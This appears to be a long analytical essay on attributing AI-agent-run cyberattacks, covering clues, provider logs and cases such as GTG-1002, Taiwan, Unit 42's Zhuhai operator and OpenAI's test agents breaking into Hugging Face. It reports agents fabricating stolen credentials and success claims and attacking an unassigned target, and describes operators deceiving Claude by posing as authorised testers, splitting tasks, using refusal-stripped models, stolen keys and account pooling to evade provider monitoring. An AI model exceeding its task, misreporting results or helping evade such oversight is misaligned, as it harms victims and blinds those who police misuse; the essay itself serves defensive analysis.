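Agents don't take lunch breaks, unlike the Chinese officers US prosecutors indicted in 2014. In the attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, agents worked through 12 waves in about four days. Agents can also finish very quickly. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a case Microsoft described in December 2026, in which attackers planted web shells (hidden pages that run an attacker's commands) on three of an internet provider's servers within 13 minutes. CyberInsider reports that Google found one criminal had used several agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in under six hours. Six hours of activity fits into a person's day in almost any time zone, so its timing gives little indication of where the attacker is.

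Some operators send their agents instructions over the messaging app Telegram, and agent frameworks commonly save such messages. The operator still has to sleep, so an investigator who gets the saved sessions may be able to tell when the operator was awake. The victim can't tell this because it sees only the agents' activity.

Similarly, a model seldom misspells anything, so the operator's own spelling errors survive mainly in the instructions. Models make other mistakes, such as inventing facts. In one case below, an agent reported a successful break-in without evidence, and later agents kept building on the claim while more than 27 follow-up tests failed. Such mistakes help an analyst recognise a model's work, but they are poor evidence of who gave the orders, because another operator using the same model could easily get the same ones.

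### Language

A model can write in whatever language its user wants, so a fluent French email is no longer evidence that the operator speaks French. Text that the operator has to read is better evidence of which languages they know.

In November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. The attackers' system, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent, links several agents and uses both leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own machines. It watches widely used software for security updates, and when one appears, it compares the old and new code to work out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit for that flaw and runs it (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

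Google did not name a group or state behind the operation. Its evidence about the attackers is the Russian in their code. One configuration file contains an instruction to enter API keys (secret strings that give a program access to a paid service) in that file and not in a chat. The attackers' server held data stolen from French media, entertainment and education websites.

The Russian instruction about keys is better evidence of the operator's language than an ordinary comment, because someone was meant to read it. This holds even if a model wrote it, since models normally answer in the user's language. But Russian speakers live in many countries, and an operator who wanted to look Russian could just ask the model for Russian comments.

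Investigators drew a similar inference in the Taiwan case. The Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace. The attackers' system ran up to eight agents at once, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and the analysis of the targets was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. But according to Paganini's *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (2026), the Traditional Chinese was in the stolen data.

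Either version fits agents that reported to their operator in Simplified Chinese and worked on Taiwanese material in Traditional Chinese, so the status reports are the useful evidence about the operator. According to a *Guardian* article reposted by Codekeeper, Dream saw a high probability that the operator was connected to China. That is reasonable, but Singapore also uses Simplified Chinese, and a connection to China does not establish a link to the Chinese state. Dream named no group, and Taiwan's digital ministry said only that the attack clearly came from overseas.

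### Choice of target

The choice of target is normally hard to disguise, but it is a weaker clue if the operator attacks almost everything or lets AI agents choose the targets.

In November 2026 the security company Acronis described a lone operator who ran twelve AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, named after the operator's system, places the operator in Taiwan. The victims included Taiwanese emergency services, and an analyst who knew only that might well have suspected Beijing. Acronis could not tell whether the operator had any affiliation, and presumed the aim was money.

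The agents also influenced which targets the operator reached. The operator had told them not to ask for guidance, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. An analyst who noticed the omission might have looked for a political reason.

An agent made a similar choice in a case investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The operator used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, through the public agent framework Hermes. When its first attack failed, the agent surveyed ten families of software and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for popular new exploits. It chose n8n, a program for automating office work, partly because 258 GitHub users had starred an exploit for it. A search found 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them and probed roughly 40, which had nothing in common except that they ran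 n8n.

The same operator also spent several days manually attacking a Malaysian government body, working more carefully and through a proxy. Unit 42 took this as a sign of stronger intent. When an operation mixes manual and AI-run attacks, the targets a person pursued are better evidence of motive than the long list the agents produced.

### Favourite tools

Public agent frameworks provide very little evidence of who is using them, unlike the rare code that linked Stuxnet to Duqu. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on defending against attackers who use ARTEX and similar public frameworks. Anyone can run a copy of ARTEX, so finding it in an intrusion identifies the software but hardly narrows the list of suspects. Google has also seen attackers use the open-source frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI against a US aerospace organisation and targets across Asia.

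Hermes appeared in the Taiwan archive and in Unit 42's case. CloudSEK, another security company, examined the files of an operator who collected the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and Hermes appeared there too. An analyst who treated Hermes as one operator's signature could mistake three operators for one.

ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft tied the intrusion at the internet provider to an attacker-run copy of CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for testing security. When the hacked servers could not connect outside the network, the attackers built a relay inside it within minutes. Microsoft saw the same habits in seven more intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities.

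The shared habits might belong to one team, or CyberStrikeAI might tend to work that way for anyone. Analysts could test this by running the platform against a similar network to see whether it behaves the same way. If it does, the habits are weak evidence that the same people were responsible. Shared control servers or stolen passwords would be much stronger evidence.

Operators still create private material. The operator Unit 42 described had written extra instruction files that taught the agent how to search for targets and attack a certain type of web terminal. If the same private file turns up in two workspaces, it is strong evidence that they are connected, just as a rare piece of code is.

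### Coding style

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a Python program that let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step of a popular server administration tool. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google may have stopped them by warning the tool's maker.

Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit's code had many explanatory notes, detailed help menus, a textbook layout and a severity score for the flaw that the model had made up. The flaw was an exception the developer had written in that contradicted the tool's own login rules, and models are good at finding flaws of this type. Google doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

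The style revealed a model and no person. Google knew that prominent criminals were involved because it had seen them planning the operation.

Comments in the code can sometimes reveal what the operator asked for. In CANFAIL, a program that Russia-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organisations, Google found comments explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing. The operator had probably asked the model for filler to hide the harmful parts. Another program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. These patterns help investigators recognise the programs, but any operator could make the same request.

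When people write code, their style can help identify them. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam et al., 2015) tested a classifier on programming contest solutions by 1,600 people, with nine files from each. The classifier relied heavily on the structure of the code and matched files to the right author 94% of the time. The researchers had labelled samples from every candidate, which an investigator rarely has.

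Coding style is also easy to change. For their 2019 paper *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Erwin Quiring, Alwin Maier and Konrad Rieck built software that rewrote programs without changing what they did. When they tested it on code by 204 programmers, the accuracy of two identification methods fell from over 88% to 1%. The software could also make one programmer's code look like another's, which is what a false flag needs. An operator who lets a model write everything hides much of their own style without trying.

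The model itself is easier to identify. In 2025 Tamas Bisztray and colleagues published *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, a study of 32,000 C programs written by eight models. Their classifier picked the right one of five leading models 95.4% of the time, and it distinguished GPT-4o from the closely related GPT-4.1 with 97.6% accuracy. But it chose only among models it had trained on. A real attacker might use a newer model, edit its code or combine the output of several models.

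### Recognising the model behind an agent

An agent's answers can also reveal which model it runs on. In *LLMmap* (2024), Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese sent up to eight carefully chosen questions to an application and used the replies to identify which of 42 model versions it was running. They were right more than 95% of the time, even when the application had hidden instructions they didn't know.

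A victim can't normally question an attacker's agent, but it can leave text where the agent will read it. Palisade Research, a US research group, tried this in 2024 with a decoy server that contained hidden instructions for models. The researchers also timed the replies, since a model answers faster than a person. Over about three months they recorded more than eight million hacking attempts and found eight probable AI agents. They distinguished agents from people and ordinary programs but didn't try to identify the models. A defender could in principle plant questions like those in LLMmap to identify the model, though the operator could configure the agent's framework to ignore them.

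Identifying the model may be hard even with the attacker's files. Lee reports in *Dark models* (2026) that Dream had the whole archive from the Taiwan attack and still could not determine which model the agents used. Any identification may also become outdated, because operators can swap models. SecFlow, a private framework that the security company Hunt.io examined, had settings for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen and could switch between them without changing the agents' tasks (*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, 2026).

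Knowing the model also does little to identify its user, since a model like DeepSeek has millions of users. Investigators mainly learn which company to ask for records, if the model runs on a company's servers.

### How much is a clue worth if anyone can plant it?

Agents make some clues cheap to fake, and an example with invented numbers can show how much that matters. An investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain suspect is behind an intrusion. She finds a clue that would appear with probability 0.8 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is not. Bayes' rule gives the new chance that he is guilty:

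(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 89%

Now suppose that other attackers like to imitate him, so that the clue appears half the time when he is innocent:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 = 62%

The clue nearly settled the question before, but now it barely helps. The suspect can also tell his agents to avoid leaving it. If it then appears only 40% of the time when he is guilty, the chance that he is guilty falls to 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%, so finding the clue counts slightly in his favour.

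Investigators seldom start with a 50% chance that a particular suspect is responsible. With ten equally likely suspects, each starts at 10%. The original clue would raise one suspect's chance to 47%, but the version that others plant half the time would raise it only to 15%.

Nobody knows how often attackers plant false clues. A rate of 50% is probably far too high for clues like Olympic Destroyer's forged header, which took skill and still failed, but it is more plausible for Russian comments in code, which took an operator one sentence. Analysts should therefore give less weight to clues that a model can produce on request, but not to those that require somebody else's servers, accounts or history.

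### What agents leave on servers

Unit 42's case began when the agent, Hermes, exposed its operator's files by mistake. The operator sent it a command over Telegram, and Hermes started a file server to share some files. It ran the server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder, so anyone on the internet could read everything there, including API keys, lists of targets, attack scripts, the history of typed commands and the agent's session logs.

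The operator had tried to avoid this sort of exposure by emptying folders after use, turning off conversation saving in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and sending Codex and Claude Code traffic through another company's proxy. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, but it used the exposed files and the operator's GitHub activity to trace the operator to two online aliases and the city of Zhuhai in southern China. It called the operator an opportunistic hacker and self-described security researcher, and did not link them to any organisation or state.

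Investigators found comparable material in other cases:

- **Prompts.** CloudSEK recovered the instructions that an operator had typed from the agents' saved sessions. They included a reusable Chinese template that falsely presented the hacking as an authorised security test.
- **Configuration files.** Hunt.io linked five exposed servers because one relay address appeared 120 times in their files. The name "Nie" recurred in the accounts for the relays and the AI services, which could be a surname, a nickname or a decoy.
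- **Personal details in generated code.** Cisco Talos found a script that a model had written for a Chinese-speaking crime group. It contained a folder path from the attacker's own computer, including the username, which was a vulgar Chinese word.
- **Notes and memory.** The same group's AI-written manual had a section that recorded a real break-in, with the victim's server names and keys.

The model repeated an old mistake when it copied a file path containing the username into a script that ended up on a public server. Someone must first have given it the path or let it see the folder. The group also left a clue of its own when it split a list of 170,000 web addresses into 17 files and used the letter "w" for ten thousand, after the Chinese word *wan*.

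Saved sessions can also show that separate investigations concern the same group. Trend Micro had a set of leaked conversations between an AI agent and the hackers it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040, who broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The details matched a news report exactly, and the indicators of compromise in a later technical report confirmed that all three sources described the same group. The evidence did not establish who the group was.

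An AI agent can leave an unusually complete record of its reasoning. The system in the Taiwan attack scored its own findings, estimated each line of attack's chance of success and discarded seven false alarms. It gave one route a 99% chance, and 84 of the 85 cracked accounts then worked. Investigators who find such notes can reconstruct the attack without guessing the reason for each step. They still have to check the notes against the victim's logs, since agents make things up.

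Some operators try to keep access keys from leading back to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a China-linked group use software that pools accounts at several AI providers and sends many users' requests through them. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 10,000 relay servers hiding malicious AI use originating in China. A key on an attacker's server may therefore belong to a reseller with thousands of customers.

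BOSSAI left a record partly because its operator could not use the best models for attacks. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to look for weak points or exploit them. Chinese models also refused, and some lectured the operator on cyber law. The operator turned to "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and ran them locally. They were weaker and made more mistakes. No AI provider would have logs of what those local models did, but Acronis could examine the operator's whole working environment.

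All of these workspaces became evidence because somebody exposed or leaked them. The sample consists of careless operators, so it can't be used to estimate how often careful ones leave files that investigators can find. An intelligence service could run its agents on a machine that accepts no outside connections and delete it afterwards. Someone could also plant a workspace and use a model to write hundreds of convincing files for it. Stolen data that matches the victim's would show that the files came from the attack, though the name on an account could still be false.

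### Did the traffic pass through consumer devices?

The published accounts of these cases give a lot of detail about the agents and much less about the route.

| Case | Level of attribution reached | Consumer devices in the route |
|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | A language; no operator, group or state named | Otto mentions none |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Probable connection to China; no operator or group named | SecureWorld mentions none |
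| BOSSAI | One operator in Taiwan; affiliation unclear | Acronis' summary mentions none |
| ARTEX | None from the framework alone | Depends on who runs the copy |
| Login-bypass exploit | Criminals, through evidence other than the code | The planned mass attack may never have begun |
| Unit 42's operator | Two aliases and a city | A proxy in the Malaysian attack, of unstated type |
| SecFlow | A Chinese-speaking operator and a recurring name | Two relays listed by address, of unstated type |

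None of these accounts links an AI-run campaign to a large covert network. The closest cases involve using AI to help build one. APT27 used Gemini to help write a network manager that listed routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices as supported types. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks APT27 may have used mobile connections to get home internet addresses. This is good evidence that a state-linked group used AI to help write a tool for managing relays, but not that AI agents then attacked anyone through them.

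Security Arsenal's *Weaponized AI* (2026) claims that a China-aligned attacker used a DeepSeek agent to break into over 1,200 machines and turn them into a residential proxy network. This is one security vendor's account, and even if it is right, the network was far smaller than NetNut's, which had two million devices.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has combined agents with a good covert network, because an operator who did would be harder to catch and so less likely to appear in a published investigation. Combining them also wouldn't take much work. SecFlow's agents already had instructions to send their traffic through relays, and the operator kept the relay addresses in a configuration file. Replacing those addresses with a login to a covert network might mean changing only a few lines.

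That file would then contain the network's address and the operator's login details. If the agent exposed its workspace, as Unit 42's did, investigators could identify the network and the operator's account on it without tracing any routers.

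## What can AI companies see that victims cannot?

A careful operator won't leave a workspace open to the internet. But if George's agents run on a commercial model, their framework sends much of the workspace's contents to the AI provider, and George can't delete the provider's copy.

### What a provider's records contain

An AI provider normally has the email address and payment method a customer uses, and the IP addresses they connect from. The FBI used similar records from proxy, hosting and domain companies to find Denis Obrezko. The provider also has the text of the customer's requests, which may include the instruction to look for the stolen files. A victim has to guess the attacker's aim from which files were taken.

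The provider can also see one customer's work against many victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an operator who broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took over the central account server of a North African government agency. Each victim could examine only its own break-in, and nothing in a hotel's network would have shown that the same operator had copied a drone maker's email.

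Some customers reveal far more about themselves. In the same report, Anthropic traced an operation against roughly fifty organisations to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but people who use a model for hacking may well also use it for coursework and job applications.

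Anthropic did not name a sponsor for the students. Their AI agents collected military publications of the kind a state intelligence service would want and probed foreign governments, but the students concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China. Prompts can identify a person quite well without revealing the state's role, because a student has no reason to tell the model who is paying.

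The provider also can't see the route to the victim. It sees the machine that sends the requests, or Karen's address again if George puts a residential proxy in front of that machine. A provider sees much more when it runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### GTG-1002

The campaign in which Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is the best-known case that a provider has attributed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the attackers GTG-1002 (GTG is short for "generative threat group"). They targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Their framework split each attack into small tasks, such as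 scanning a network or trying a password, that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because its activity was so persistent. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimated from the pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which nobody can do by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic didn't publish the calculation behind its estimate.

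The timing of those approvals could help with attribution. A victim sees agents that work without breaks, but the provider can record the time of each human decision to move from scanning to attacking, use stolen passwords, or take particular data. Anthropic's logs would show whether the approvals fell within office hours in some time zone, but Anthropic has not published the times.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and its shorter public summary expressed high confidence in this. The full report gives no confidence level and no evidence for the attribution. It names no organisation or person and includes no addresses, payment details or samples of the operators' language. The tools were mostly public, so they don't identify anyone. The closest thing to evidence is the list of targets, which would interest a state, and signs that the operators later handed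 their access to other teams. The handover suggests an organisation, though criminals sell access too. The report makes a good case that agents did most of the work, but outsiders can't verify the Chinese state's role from it.

### GTG-20006

Anthropic published more about GTG-20006, its name for the operator behind the hotel Wi-Fi break-ins. One person involved is a Russian speaker who uses the handle "JackPoterz". Anthropic judges the methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for Cozy Bear, the group the Dutch watched through a corridor camera.

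The targets are the strongest published evidence about who ran the operation. Anthropic counted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and the operator showed a recurring interest in military drones, spending several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system from a stolen software kit. The operator also linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to browsers the operator controlled, turned off read receipts to avoid notice, and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets. Few criminals would want all of this material, though they could sell some of it.

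The report also names seven malicious programs and lists indicators of compromise. Microsoft had already described the hotel technique in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, so it had seen part of the operation from a different vantage point.

The cautious phrase "consistent with" means only that Anthropic found nothing to contradict the link to Midnight Blizzard, which is weaker than finding the link independently. If its analysts started from public reports, their agreement adds less than it seems to, because they could be repeating errors in those reports. Anyone can invent a handle, although it can be valuable evidence if the same person has used it elsewhere.

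The indicators may not stay useful for long. GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. A file fingerprint published in September can help a victim search old records, but it may not match anything the operator still uses.

### APT27's network manager

George's plan requires agents and a covert network. Google has caught APT27, a state-linked group, using Gemini to help write software for managing such a network. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the software in May 2026.

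Google inferred the program's purpose from two of its settings. The program allows up to three hops, while an ordinary VPN usually uses one, which suggests that it was meant to hide where traffic came from. Its list of supported devices includes mobile Wi-Fi units, which suggests the use of 4G or 5G SIM cards, whose traffic looks like an ordinary phone customer's. Both inferences are sensible, but they don't show who was using the program. Anybody could write one like it, and Google doesn't explain how it knew that this user was APT27.

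The case is still valuable because Google saw this software while someone was writing it. Investigators usually find a covert network once it is running, and Black Lotus Labs took three years to find Raptor Train. If the FBI later seized a relay with the same unusual settings in its code, Google's records could connect the network to whoever had asked Gemini for help.

### Can anyone check the companies' claims?

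Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 soon drew criticism. Just Security reports that some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign had been, because Claude had invented data and passwords that it claimed to have stolen. Others pointed to the poor quality of AI-written malicious software. The report also contains no addresses, domains or file fingerprints, so security teams could not search their own logs for the campaign. By contrast, when Mandiant accused the Chinese army in 2013, readers could weigh the address blocks, the keyboard settings and the memo about the fibre-optic line for themselves.

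AI companies also have an interest in how they describe attacks. Anthropic sells Claude to security teams, and the Anthropic report on GTG-1002 advises such teams to use AI for defence and mentions that the company's own investigators relied on Claude. A state-sponsored attacker is also a more impressive opponent than a student. But the incentives are mixed, because Anthropic was also admitting that Claude had helped break into companies and government agencies after users told it a fairly simple lie.

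Anthropic says it publishes because other defenders need the information. It says it notified affected organisations and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, so some people outside the company could check parts of the account. Anthropic also disclosed Claude's fabrications itself and called them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Rob Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes the December 2025 congressional testimony about the case by Logan Graham, of Anthropic's red team (staff who test models by attacking them), and Royal Hansen, a Google security engineer. Testifying puts a company's claims on the record, which constrains it somewhat, but it doesn't make the logs public. The indicators in the September 2026 report are a better answer to the critics.

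Outsiders can be most confident in an attribution when they and a provider independently identify the same operator. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations from the exposed server of the hacker in Zhuhai, who had turned off saving them, but that setting did not affect OpenAI's own safety records. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests from an account it believes belonged to the same campaign. It had flagged and disabled the account without knowing about the server, before Unit 42 shared its findings. Neither company has published the evidence that links the account to the hacker.

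### How attackers blind a provider

When attackers use a stolen API key, the provider's records lead to somebody uninvolved, much as a victim's records lead to Karen's router. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist built a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys. The activist's agents then rotated between the keys through a local proxy, so their requests blended in with the owners' own. According to Anthropic, this campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In a separate case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

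Stolen keys hide the user's account and payment details, but the provider still receives the content of the requests. Anthropic could tell that the activist spoke French, had 42 targets and had broken into at least 14 of them.

Attackers can also open accounts faster than a provider can ban them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a China-linked group, UNC6201, try to use a public script that registers premium accounts, gets past bot checks, verifies a phone number by text message and immediately cancels the subscription. Another group, UNC5673, pooled its accounts at several providers. Pooling spreads one attacker's requests over many accounts and mixes many people's requests within each account. If GTG-1002 had used thirty accounts, one for each target, each would have looked like a security tester with a single client, unless Anthropic had linked them some other way.

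Criminal chatbots can mix their customers' requests together in a similar way. SecDev's *The New Attack Surface* describes products such as WormGPT as a layer on top of existing commercial and open-source models. If the underlying model is commercial, its provider may see the requests under the chatbot seller's account, without the buyer's name.

Chinese AI companies have run such account schemes on a large scale. Just Security reports Anthropic's finding that three of them used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, to collect its answers as training material for their own models, a practice called distillation. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a keen individual might produce in a few weeks. A campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba was more conspicuous. At its peak, it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500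 accounts, or about 860 per account, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). An espionage team needs far fewer requests, so its accounts would be harder to notice.

In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe grey-market proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get around American companies' regional blocks and make users harder to trace. Other intermediaries automatically hide information about the user. The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries. Google suggests that providers analyse network data to recognise the pooling services. These methods may expose the service, but the provider would still need the service's records to find the customer, just as identifying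 a covert network doesn't identify its tenant.

An operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids providers altogether. These models have become much better at agentic tasks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the Chinese open-source model GLM-5.2 matched the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cost is the main obstacle. By August 2026, researchers at the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 had seen no incident involving the more powerful Chinese model Kimi K3, and believed hackers found it too expensive to run.

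### Chinese models and Kang Lee's closing window

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology argued in September 2026 that investigators are becoming less able to see how attackers use AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish cases of misuse, but the companies behind Chinese models don't. Lee concludes that attacks run with Chinese models are harder to trace and stop, and that hackers who choose them escape the authorities' attention. In February 2025, Uren's *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* predicted that the models would give Chinese cyber spies a capability of their own.

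Lee's main evidence comes from TeamT5. NDTV's syndicated article *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports TeamT5's finding that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 IP addresses and map a company's domains. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails".

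The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found something similar when it tested the models. According to Lawfare, an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, was 12 times more likely than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to follow malicious instructions.

The doubling is weaker evidence than the examples. It comes from comparing attacks before and after the groups adopted AI, and other things may have changed in the same period. TeamT5 also said it couldn't always identify the model. Its researchers thought the model was probably DeepSeek in the case of a third group, Huapi, which attacked a Taiwanese company's email system. Investigators also had trouble identifying the model used in the intrusion into Taiwanese government systems that July.

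Another problem for Lee's argument is that a Chinese model is not always a private one. The Zhuhai hacker in Unit 42's case sent requests straight to DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could presumably have kept them. A foreign investigator can't easily get any such records, but Chinese police could, and this hacker's agent was attacking systems in China. The hacker used a proxy for Claude and Codex but not for DeepSeek. Unit 42 believes the proxy was meant to reduce traceability. It may also have been a way around American companies' restrictions on Chinese users, so the hacker didn't necessarily fear Anthropic's logs more than DeepSeek's.

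TeamT5 also made its findings without DeepSeek's help, using scripts and logs obtained from the hackers' side. Lee is right that Chinese companies' silence removes an early warning, but an investigator who obtains the attackers' own files can still find the model's name, the prompts and sometimes the operator.

### How much malicious use still reaches American companies?

Many hackers still use AI providers that look for them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a year of accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The study covered 832 accounts and 13,873 recorded actions, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. It included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

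The 832 accounts are a minimum count for one company. Their share of all malicious use is unknown, since nobody can count what people do on private hardware. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more skilled attackers may deliberately avoid monitored models, so the data probably understates their activity. Anthropic's cases also all involve Claude, because the company can only see how its own models are used.

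Cases that outside investigators uncovered through the attackers' own files or servers are a fairer test, because those investigators would have found a private model as easily as a commercial one.

| Case | Models found | Could an American provider have records? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai, found by Unit 42 | DeepSeek for the attacks; Claude and Codex tried through a proxy | Yes, and OpenAI had disabled an account |
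| Attacks on Thai, Afghan and Taiwanese targets, found by Hunt.io | Claude Code and DeepSeek | Yes |
| Seller of hacking software, described by NDTV | ChatGPT | Yes |
| SecFlow, found by Hunt.io | Settings for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen | Only if the operator used Claude |
| BOSSAI, found by Acronis | Commercial models to build the system; modified local models for the attacks | Possibly for the building, not for the attacks |

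In three of the five cases, the attackers sent at least some work to an American company. We can't tell how common this is from five cases of people who left their files exposed, but they show that some hackers still use American models despite having access to DeepSeek.

SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek together to think through ways around defences, rework exploits and make phishing pages. Hunt.io found 13 of their servers in Hong Kong. Anthropic could have seen only the work sent to Claude.

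Staff at the software seller, a startup with about ten employees, had copied the database of a Western think tank employee's Signal messages from a computer there, and they asked ChatGPT to help build a module to decrypt it. The security company CyCraft learned this from thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. The startup sold its tools to at least four hacking groups, and activity linked to one of them overlaps with Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. OpenAI might be able to identify the startup from its records of that conversation, but it could not tell from them which customer later used the module.

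Attackers use American models despite the risk that their activity will be logged because the models are better, according to TeamT5, which calls Western models "highly sought-after". A group it tracks as Slime22 got Claude Code to help it move around inside a Taiwanese technology company by posing as an engineer running tests, the same lie that GTG-1002 had told. As open models improve and get cheaper to run, attackers will have less reason to take this risk. In February 2026, Lawfare was already more worried about attacks that go undetected, because Anthropic had caught GTG-1002 only by monitoring its own platform.

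For now, even a Chinese service can sometimes forward an attacker's requests to an American one. Otto reports Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One request contained surveillance footage of a person someone was tracking, and Anthropic thinks the user probably belonged to the Chinese army. Anthropic could read the request, but the user's account details were in China.

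## How was the Hugging Face attack traced to OpenAI?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could hack, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Although the agents ran on its own servers, OpenAI took seven days after the attack ended to find out that they were responsible.

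Investigators can seldom check an attribution against a known answer. Here they can, because OpenAI has admitted responsibility. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face have also published detailed accounts, so outsiders can see which clues correctly pointed to OpenAI.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents take over an outside machine |
| 11 July | They enter Hugging Face's internal systems |
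| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and reports that an AI agent system carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to misbehaving agents in its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI says in public that its models were responsible |

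### What Hugging Face could see

Within days, Hugging Face worked out how the intruders had operated. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, and that the system seemed to be built on a framework for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it published the disclosure.

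The agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests full of real attack code. Forlini (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's models in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The summary of its full timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

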